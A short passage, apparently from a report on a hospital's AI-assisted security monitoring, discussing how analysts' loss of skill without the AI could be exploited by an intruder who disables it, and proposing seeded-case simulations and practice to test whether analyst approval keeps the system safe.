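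But outages may not happen at random. An intruder who knows that analysts do badly without the AI could disable it before attacking the medication server, and the 26 per cent miss rate would then apply to the attack that matters most. Analysts who lose skill could also become worse at noticing the AI's mistakes while it is working. None of the colonoscopy studies measured this. If analysts wrongly approve more seeded cases and do worse without the AI in the simulations, the hospital should give them more practice without it, then test again whether their approval still makes the system safer.
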